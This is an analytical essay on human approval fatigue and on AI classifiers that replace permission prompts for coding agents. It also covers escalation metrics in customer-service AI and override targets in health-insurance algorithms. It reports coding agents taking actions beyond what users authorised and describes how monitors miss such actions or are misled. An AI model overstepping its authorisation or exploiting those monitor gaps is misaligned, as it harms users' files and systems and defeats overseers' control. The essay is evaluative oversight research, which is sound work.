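### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate is partly to be expected even from careful users, because most commands are routine. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. Still, the gap suggests that users engage more with plans than with repeated requests to run commands.

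People who answer a long series of similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate their care in surveys, so they may read requests less carefully than these figures suggest.

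Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that warnings alone won't restore developers' attention, though it doesn't mean that knowing about incidents makes people careless.

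Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told it not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. An approval rate counts only the prompts that users still see, so it leaves out the sessions with the least supervision.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a script called "setup", for example, doesn't show the code inside, so even an attentive reviewer would have little basis for judging it.

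### A classifier in place of the prompts

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, released in March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Instead of asking the user, Claude Code sends potentially risky actions to a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks them. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August.

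Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification can't influence it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and consult a person.

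The classifier works in two stages. A quick first filter blocked 8.5% of actions in ordinary internal traffic and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the filter flags, reduced interruptions by cutting the false blocks to 0.4%, but it raised the misses to 17%. The dangerous actions were 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

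In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, most blocks could be mistaken. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would block about 8 of those and about 40 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six blocks would be unnecessary. An operator that judged classifiers by how often users overturned their blocks would rate this one poorly, but would find no overturned blocks for a classifier that never blocked anything.

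### A test with 1,053 people

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with a coding agent in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it had no effect, but the vendor recorded the tester's decision. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

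The published totals give the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. If the testers had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have caught only six more commands, raising the total to 89.6%. This assumes that they would have paid no more attention to the few remaining prompts than to the original stream, which the study didn't test.

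People also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

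There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to ordinary work. The testers had none of their own files at risk and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this test, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

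Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its own product, so outside replication would be valuable. Willison (2026), an independent developer, responded in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

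### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

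This evidence comes from real work, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, so they could look worse even if manual review were safer.

The comparison also depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose manual and auto mode have the same number of sessions, and 63 sessions in each mode involve serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including every harmful one, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions will be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look safer only because the systems had flagged more of its harmless sessions. Nothing in the publication suggests that this happened, but the published percentages don't rule it out.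 Comparing the share of all sessions that involved serious harm would be more informative, preferably with users randomly assigned to a mode.

### Ambiguous requests

The first independent evaluation of auto mode gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as asking the agent to clean up old items without saying which ones. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authority. Some of these never reached the classifier, because auto mode exempts certain kinds of action. Among the actions the classifier did examine, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

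These rates don't contradict the 17% Anthropic reported for real cases. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets close together to make the decision hard, and they describe the benchmark as a stress test. They tested only one model, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings. But the results show how much an error rate depends on the cases tested. A supplier could report a low error rate on obvious dangers even if its reviewer did badly on vague requests.

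Nobody has published how well people do on the same 128 requests. They might do better than on the commands in Anthropic's experiment, since users know which items they meant, while the classifier has to infer this from a few messages. Ambiguous requests may therefore be the best use of a person's limited attention, especially if the agent asks "Do you mean these three?" instead of asking permission to run a long command.

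### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can act without asking permission. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a separate AI agent decides whether Codex may take an action outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use.

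| What happened | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved by Auto-review | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer alternative | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone. With Auto-review only three did, so the share of actions passed to a person fell from 7.2% to 0.03%. The drop didn't require Codex to get any better at judging its own actions. An operator with an escalation target would record a large improvement, but whether it was one depends on what people would have done with the other 717 requests.

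Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users inside OpenAI had approved, which shows that it rarely blocks requests that users would approve. This is weaker evidence that the approvals were right, because the users may have been clicking through the prompts too. A more useful figure is its 90.3% denial rate on artificial cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security or deleting something permanently. Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases because dangerous actions are rare in real traffic. They caution that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and that it does not review what the agent does inside the sandbox.

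### Approval rates and prompt counts as targets

A high approval rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate, since good proposals and inattentive reviewers can both produce it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations using reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten submissions. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last.

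Yu and colleagues think that declining scrutiny is the best explanation. Approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during the study, and if their code improved, it would deserve more approvals and fewer comments. Without a separate measure of code quality, even this fairly detailed record isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, and a manager who has only an approval rate knows much less.

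Treating approvals as a record of what users want is also risky. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a developer rewarded an agent for proposing actions that people approve, tired reviewers would teach it that almost any action is acceptable.

Asking for more approvals may not help either, because each extra prompt can weaken the review of the others. Suppose 20 of an agent's actions in a session are dangerous. If the operator asks only about the riskiest kinds of action, 12 of the 20 might come up for review. At the early-session rate of 17% in Anthropic's experiment, people would stop about two. If the operator asks about everything, all 20 come up, but at the later rate of 5%, people would stop only one. To stop as many as the narrower policy, the broader one would have to bring 3.4 times as many dangerous actions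 up for review.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions, though. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as payments and deletions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action individually. Another group first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. That group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, while the group that reviewed every action blocked about 60%.

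Most people in the rules group had chosen "ask" and then approved the excessive actions when the agent asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The two groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so Yan can't say which difference mattered. But both groups did far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Yan's sessions were short, the actions were familiar, and more than a third of them were excessive, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a long series of safe ones. People's ability to catch errors evidently depends on what the agent asks them and how often they should refuse.

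Approval prompts might also restrain the agent. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested several coding agents on harmless tasks and measured how often they did things outside the request. The rate was between 5.4% and 27.7% for three products with permissive settings, and between 0.2% and 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before continuing. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate varied from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. The products differ in other ways, so asking may not be the cause of the lower rate. But an operator that plans to remove prompts because people approve nearly all of them should first check whether the agent attempts more actions outside the request without them.

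## Company records from customer service agents

Companies manage escalation rates more openly in customer service than elsewhere, and some vendors base their prices on them. But most of the published figures come from the companies that sell the agents, and many of those figures count a silent customer as a success. A customer who gets a useless answer may just close the window, and the operator may never know, whereas a programmer usually finds out when a coding agent deletes the wrong folder.

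### Three ways to count the same conversations

Companies report containment, deflection and resolution. Containment is the share of conversations that never reach an employee. Deflection is the share of requests for an employee that the agent prevents, which depends on how many people would have contacted an employee without the agent. Nobody can observe that number, so companies estimate it or report containment and call it deflection. Resolution is the share of conversations in which the agent solved the problem. The agent seldom receives confirmation that it did, so each vendor uses a rule to decide which conversations count as resolved.

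Suppose an online shop's agent has 1,000 conversations in a week.

| What happened | Conversations |
| --- | --- |
| The customer confirmed that the answer helped | 150 |
| The answer helped, and the customer left without saying so | 300 |
| The answer didn't help, and the customer gave up | 150 |
| The agent asked a question, and the customer left without replying | 50 |
| The agent collected the details of a claim and passed it to the refunds team, as the shop had instructed | 100 |
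| The customer asked for a person, or the agent couldn't help | 250 |

Suppose also that 800 of these customers would have contacted an employee without the agent, and that the next day the shop gets calls from 50 of those who gave up. Employees then deal with 350 handovers and 50 calls, or 400 requests instead of 800.

| Measure | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| Containment | 65% |
| Resolution, counting silence after an answer | 60% |
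| Resolution, counting only confirmations | 15% |
| Deflection | 50% |
| Problems the agent really solved | 45% |

The shop can calculate the first three rates from its logs, but not the last two. If another 100 customers had given up after the agent's answer instead of asking for a person, containment would have risen to 75% and the broader resolution rate to 70%, even though the agent would have solved no more problems.

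### What Fin charges for

Fin is a customer service agent from Intercom, a software company that later took the product's name. Intercom launched it in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes Intercom as charging only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. But under the billing rules in Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution also occurs when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, which Intercom calls an assumed resolution. When Fin runs on another company's help desk software, it assumes a resolution after 24 hours of silence. Sher confirms that the operator therefore pays $0.99 even when a customer leaves out of frustration.

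Some of the rules protect the operator. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. It doesn't charge when Fin only returns a greeting, or when Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. But if the customer phones the shop instead, the charge presumably stands. The rule for calls that Fin answers is looser still, because Intercom counts an outcome when the call ends after Fin has answered at least one question.

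Intercom generally doesn't charge for a handover if the customer asks for a person, Fin detects frustration or Fin can't answer. Sher describes an exception that applies when an operator has Fin collect information before passing a customer on. If a customer asks for a person and then goes quiet at this stage, the conversation still counts as resolved and the operator pays. This seems to conflict with Sher's promise, elsewhere on the same page, of no charge if a customer asks for a person "at any point". Under the exception, an operator could raise its resolution rate by having Fin ask customers more questions before handing them over.

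### From resolutions to outcomes

On 12 March 2026, Intercom began charging for "outcomes", which include some handovers. Operators can write a Procedure, a series of steps for Fin to follow in a particular kind of case, and end it with a handover to an employee. Fin might gather the facts of a disputed payment, update the records, and leave the final decision to a person. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) argues that Fin has done useful work in such a case, and that the old pricing didn't count it. A completed Procedure that ends in a planned handover now costs $0.99, the same as a resolution.

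Under the old rules, the shop would be charged 600 times for its week, or $594. Under the new rules, it would be charged 700 times, or $693, for the same conversations if it had set up its 100 refund handovers as a Procedure. Those handovers would be free if the shop had written the same instruction in its general escalation settings, so whether a handover counts as a success depends partly on where the operator entered the instruction.

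The change gives Intercom less reason to discourage planned handovers. Intercom still earns nothing from handovers that Fin initiates outside a Procedure, which are the ones that require judgement. In sales, Intercom is paid more for handovers, charging $9.99 when Fin identifies a promising buyer and routes them, for example, to a call with the sales team.

### Does the price discourage handovers?

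Intercom argues that paying by result aligns the vendor's interests with the buyer's, because the vendor's revenue depends on how well the agent performs. The buyer can also easily compare the price of a resolution with the cost of an employee's time, and doesn't pay for conversations the agent fails to handle.

Decagon, a competitor, sells its agent per resolution or per conversation. The price per resolution is higher, and customers who choose that option aren't charged for escalations. Jiang (2024), in *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*, reports that most of Decagon's customers choose to pay per conversation. He argues that per-conversation pricing gives Decagon no incentive to push partial resolutions and avoids arguments over whether a case counts as resolved when an upset customer leaves.

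The concern is reasonable because the vendor, unlike the gatekeeper with a bonus for solved problems, also gets paid when a customer gives up. Suppose Fin has a 20% chance of solving a difficult claim and, when it fails, half of the customers ask for a person and half leave silently. An attempt then has a 60% chance of producing a charge and earns the vendor about $0.59 on average, while an immediate handover outside a Procedure earns nothing. Even if Fin had no chance of solving the claim, an attempt would earn about $0.50 on average.

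Payment per conversation removes this incentive but weakens the reward for improving the agent, since the vendor earns the same when the agent fails. It may also encourage the vendor to spend as little as possible on each conversation. It doesn't change the operator's incentives, because operators want high deflection rates however they pay. Jiang also promotes Decagon's high rates.

Salesforce, a large business software company, offers both models. Its *Agentforce Pricing* lists $2 per conversation and $2 per resolution for its Help Agent. Salesforce advertises the per-resolution price with the words "you only pay when it works". In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Martin asked Salesforce executive Prasad Raje what happens when a customer goes quiet. Salesforce counts the conversation as resolved after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone, provided it has had more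 than two turns and the customer has neither given feedback nor asked for a person. Asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why customers leave or what they do next.

One useful feature of Raje's rules is that explicit feedback outweighs silence. The customer isn't charged after saying the agent didn't help, but praising the agent can trigger the charge even after a handover. A vendor can therefore earn money from a good handover, but only if customers leave feedback.

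This evidence concerns incentives, and none of these companies has published a comparison of the same agent under both prices. Vendors also have reasons not to exploit the rules, since operators can read the conversations and cancel their contracts. Fin's average resolution rate was 67% in March 2026. Salesforce (2026) reported that it was 76% by September, when Salesforce completed its purchase of the company. The published averages don't separate confirmed resolutions from assumed ones, so the rise could mean that Fin solves more problems, that its operators have changed, or that more customers leave without complaining.

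Fin says its latest answering model produced 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the previous one, with 16.5% fewer invented statements. Confirmed resolutions are the stricter measure, so this is better evidence that customers benefited, though it still comes from the vendor. To learn what happened to the silent customers, an operator could contact a random sample of them a few days later and ask whether they still had the problem.

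### How Fin decides to escalate

In Yarullin (2025), in *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question*, an Intercom scientist describes the model that makes Fin's escalation decisions. It reads the conversation and the operator's escalation guidelines, then chooses one of three options:

- hand the customer over at once
- ask whether the customer would like a person
- let Fin continue

The second option is a sensible addition to the usual choice between acting and escalating, because customers often know better than the agent whether an answer helped.

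Intercom first used a general language model to decide when Fin, its customer service agent, should escalate to a person. The company added rules that stopped Fin from offering a human agent twice in a row, or from escalating on a customer's first message unless a guideline allowed it. Such rules lower the escalation rate regardless of whether a case needs a person.

Intercom then trained smaller models on 100,000 examples, using the large model's decisions as the correct answers. The smaller models matched those decisions about 97% of the time. Another version, for English conversations without guidelines, reached 98%, but by then 75% of Fin's traffic involved guidelines. The final version is a small text classifier with three outputs trained together on 4 million examples: the decision, a reason from eight categories, and the guidelines that apply. Its decisions were 97.4% accurate on the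 evaluation set.

In production, this classifier handles 90% of cases with an accuracy above 98%. A language model handles the other 10%, which are mostly very long or complex. The accuracy figure therefore leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to decide well.

Accuracy here means agreement with a label. Yarullin doesn't explain who or what labelled the 4 million examples, or how often the right answer was to escalate. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 decisions should be handovers. A model that never escalated would be 96% accurate. A model with 98% accuracy would make 20 mistakes, and if all 20 were missed handovers, half the customers who needed a person wouldn't get one. An operator would learn more from separate error rates for missed and needless handovers.

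Perfect agreement with the labels wouldn't show that customers benefited, because the labels follow the guidelines. If a guideline tells Fin to hand over every question about a specific order, the correct label is to escalate, even though Fin might be able to look up the order in seconds. An accurate model will also keep a type of complaint away from employees if a guideline wrongly tells it to.

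Intercom also ran an A/B test comparing the new system with the old one. The new system significantly increased the resolution rate, including confirmed resolutions. It also made decisions half a second faster and cut the cost per resolution by about 3%. The increase in confirmed resolutions is the best sign here that customers benefited, but Yarullin doesn't say how large it was. He also doesn't report customer satisfaction or what happened to customers the new model kept from reaching an employee.

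Operators can also tell Fin not to escalate. Intercom announced in *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* (February 2026) that Fin would follow such instructions more reliably and continue the conversation without a handover. Operators who already had these instructions in place didn't have to change anything, so their escalation rates could have fallen after the update even if their customers and instructions stayed the same. Such instructions can be useful, for example to keep password resets out of a busy queue. The announcement gives no figures, and it doesn't explain what Fin does when a customer covered by the instructions asks for a person.

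### Salesforce's steady 32%

Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index*, published in August 2026, draws on usage data from businesses that ran the company's agents between February 2025 and April 2026. It reports that the agents handled 170 times more customer service chats, while the share escalated to people held steady at 32%. It also states that agents "consistently solved 7 out of 10" chats without human help. That is roughly the 68% that were not escalated, so "solved" probably means only that nobody escalated the chat. The figure would then be a containment rate, which counts customers who gave up as successes.

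Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index Second Edition* describes the growth differently, as a 170-fold increase in the share of service sessions that agents handled. If that is right, the share must have started below 0.6%, because it can't exceed 100%. Salesforce concludes that the steady rate proves agents can scale "without degrading the customer experience".

The data can't support that conclusion. Suppose that of the first 100 chats, agents escalated 32 and solved 60, and 8 customers gave up. Of 17,000 later chats, they escalated 5,440 and solved 8,500, and 3,060 customers gave up. The escalation rate was 32% both times, but the share of customers who gave up rose from 8% to 18%.

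Agents could also have improved while the rate stayed constant. Salesforce reports that the average agent went from two skills to six during 2025, so agents may have been taking on harder problems and escalating the same share of them. Changes in the mix of businesses and questions could also have cancelled each other out, as the changes in the midwives' referrals did.

Salesforce included only businesses with active agents in every month of the period, which leaves out any company that switched its agent off after complaints. It also doesn't define an escalation or explain whether large companies count for more in the average. In *Salesforce Says Agentforce Adoption Is Accelerating*, Willing (2026) likewise names unclear measures of success as one factor that could decide whether wider use improves customers' experience.

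If Salesforce counted consistently, the proportion of chats reaching employees did not surge as the number of chats grew rapidly. But at the same rate, 170 times more chats still produce 170 times more escalations. How much work the agents saved depends on how many of those customers would otherwise have gone straight to an employee. Nothing in the index suggests that the businesses were aiming for 32%, so the figure isn't evidence about the effect of a target.

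### Klarna's return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known company to have reconsidered how it ran customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in a month, about two thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 employees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service and that this had lowered quality, Finextra reported. CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* reported that he also wanted customers to know they could always reach a person.

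This is an unusually direct statement that a company gave too much weight to one measure, but Siemiatkowski was talking about cost, not an escalation target. Klarna also did not replace its assistant with people. Fortune (2025) found that the new scheme began with two freelance employees, and CX Dive reported that the assistant still handled two thirds of inquiries. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that, by early 2026, Klarna estimated the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time employees.

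It is also unclear how quality fell. CX Dive reported a 25% drop in repeat issues since the assistant's launch, which suggests quality improved, although the drop could also come from customers who stopped asking. The assistant may not have been reluctant to escalate. When the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested it in 2024, he complained that it recited the documentation and quickly passed him to human support.

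### A voice bot at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank estimated that the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The employees' union, the Finance Sector Union, disputed this and took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union said that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer calls.

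In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It also conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose employees used to answer 20,000 calls a week, and demand then grew to 23,000. If a bot handled 2,000 of those, employees would still answer 21,000, or 1,000 more than before. To plan its staffing, the bank has to predict total demand as well as how many calls the bot will handle. The union says management admitted it had not considered that the increase would last for months.

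The case shows the risk of cutting staff based on an estimate of how many calls a bot will deflect. If the bank had gone ahead with the cuts, callers would have waited longer for a person even if the bot had escalated exactly the right calls. The case doesn't show that the bot gave bad answers or kept callers from reaching employees, because the bank published neither the bot's escalation rate nor any measure of how callers fared.

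### The right to reach a person

Siemiatkowski's promise of a person for anyone who wants one is company policy, which a later manager could change. A legal right is harder to weaken for the sake of a containment target. European Union Directive 2023/2673 created a limited right of this kind for financial services that consumers buy at a distance, but not for ordinary retail purchases. Since June 2026, member states have had to ensure that these consumers can obtain human intervention when a seller uses online tools such as chatbots. The right applies before the consumer signs a contract, and afterwards only in justified cases.

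Where customers have a legal right to speak to a person, that right sets a minimum escalation rate. If 8% of customers ask for a person, an operator can't lawfully cap handovers at 5%, however good its agent is. The right does less for customers who believe a wrong answer, because they have no reason to ask. To protect them, the agent has to escalate without being asked, or somebody has to check the conversations it didn't hand over.

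## Case reports in which override rates were managed

People overruled software long before language-model agents existed, and some organisations responded to how often they did. A US health insurer reportedly pressed its staff to stay close to an algorithm's predictions, and the US immigration agency changed its algorithm to suit its officers. California required self-driving car companies to publish how often people or software ended automated driving, and banks limited how often loan officers could depart from a credit score.

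### Nursing home stays at naviHealth

UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, owns naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans provide older Americans with their public health coverage. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of 6 million others and estimates how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. An employee who keeps approving days beyond that estimate is in effect overriding it.

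Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth had limited such departures. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' summary, *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), case managers first had to keep stays within 3% of the projected days, and naviHealth later narrowed the margin to 1%. STAT's Online Journalism Awards entry, *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% as an overall target and says employees who didn't follow the predictions closely could lose their jobs.

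Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges both the 1% target and the discipline. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies that paragraph in one sentence. A parallel suit against another insurer, *Barrows et al v. Humana Inc* (2024), makes the same allegation about naviHealth. The Humana suit adds little independent support, because both complaints draw on STAT's reporting.

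If the target was real, it was very tight. For a patient with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is four hours. A target for all of a case manager's patients combined would be looser, since long and short stays can cancel out. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 16 days, for a total of 320 days. A 3% margin allows 9.6 extra days, enough for one patient to stay another week. A 1% margin allows 3.2 days, so that patient could stay the extra week only if others left early.

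A case manager with a small caseload would miss the 1% target most of the time by chance alone. If the predictions are right on average but individual stays typically differ from them by six days, the average for 20 patients will typically be off by 1.3 days, or 8%. Reducing that error to 1% would take about 1,400 patients. With so few patients, the case manager could meet the target reliably only by ending stays on the predicted day.

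### Who decides to refer a patient

UnitedHealth Group's main defence is that the staff who follow patients can't deny care. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that its roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but must refer any case they can't approve to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The company therefore argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant to the lawsuit.

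That argument leaves out the referral, which is an escalation. A patient can lose coverage only after a coordinator refers the case, so pressure on coordinators can increase denials even if the physicians are independent. Suppose the physicians wrongly deny 10% of referred patients who still need care. If coordinators refer 20 such patients, two lose coverage, and if they refer 80, eight do. According to the same filing, coordinators use nH Predict to help choose each patient's review dates, although they set the final schedule themselves.

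There is also some evidence that the physicians weren't independent. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that they deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. STAT's first article, available on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describes Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. A naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's 16.6-day prediction two days before her insurer issued the denial. But this was in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer.

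The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota sided with the patients on the coordinators' records. Its *Order* (2026), issued in March, calls the records "directly relevant" and requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on coordinators' performance, pay and discipline going back to November 2017. These documents could settle whether the target existed and what happened to people who missed it. The court has not yet ruled on whether nH Predict decided coverage.

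Only two contract claims remain, because a judge ruled in 2025 that federal Medicare law overrides the others. The question is whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In May, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to proceed as a class, in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*. Under that schedule, the case won't be ready for trial until December 2027. UnitedHealth has meanwhile changed naviHealth's name to Home & Community Care, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

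### What happened to denials

The best figures come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which obtained internal data from three insurers. The report gives the share of requests for advance approval that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, initially refused.

| Type of care requested | 2019 | 2022 |
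| --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| All post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |

2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. The last row shows how an overall rate can hide the striking increase. But the increase isn't evidence that the reported target worked, because the table covers admissions and the target was for length of stay. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that nH Predict made no decisions about admission.

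Other things also changed in those years. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a separate model that automatically approved some requests and set others aside for review. Denials rose in the tests, and the company's minutes attribute the rise to evidence the original reviewers had missed. The Senate report relies on press coverage for the claim that staff had goals tied to an algorithm. The records therefore show that denials rose after naviHealth took over, but not that the takeover caused the rise.

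The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* mentions a peer-reviewed study that found nH Predict reduced coverage of post-acute care by 13%. That study would be better evidence about the algorithm, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of telling staff to follow it.

Patients at first paid for wrong denials themselves. In 2020, the algorithm predicted a 15-day nursing home stay for Dolores Millam, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after that period ended. She couldn't put weight on her broken leg, stayed for nearly three months and ran up a bill of almost $40,000. A judge later ordered full payment. Walter also won her case, but it took more than a year, and by then she had spent her life savings.

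### Appeals as a count of errors

UnitedHealthcare was monitoring successful appeals, which are also overrides. An internal email from January 2023 referred to "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" for post-acute care. A working group discussed collecting better clinical information at the start, which would help every patient, and using machine learning to flag cases that resembled past appeals.

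The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that this second idea was aimed at denials likely to be appealed rather than at wrongful denials in general. For example, suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 patients, ten of them appeal and nine win. If a model identifies those ten in advance and the insurer approves them, the successful appeals disappear, but 90 people still go without care. The report doesn't say whether the company carried out the plans described in the emails.

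Appeals are a poor measure of error because few people file them, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest. Insurers reverse most of the denials that patients appeal. But when federal inspectors re-examined a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019, they found that 13% of the denied requests should have been approved.

### A referral rate at CVS

The Senate report also contains a rare example of a manager treating an escalation rate as a goal. In January 2022, a senior employee at CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, sent their boss a list of goals for the year. It included the "MD referral rate", or how often staff passed requests to doctors. According to the investigators, the boss wanted to reduce only unnecessary referrals, but implied that success would depend on how often the doctors denied the cases they received.

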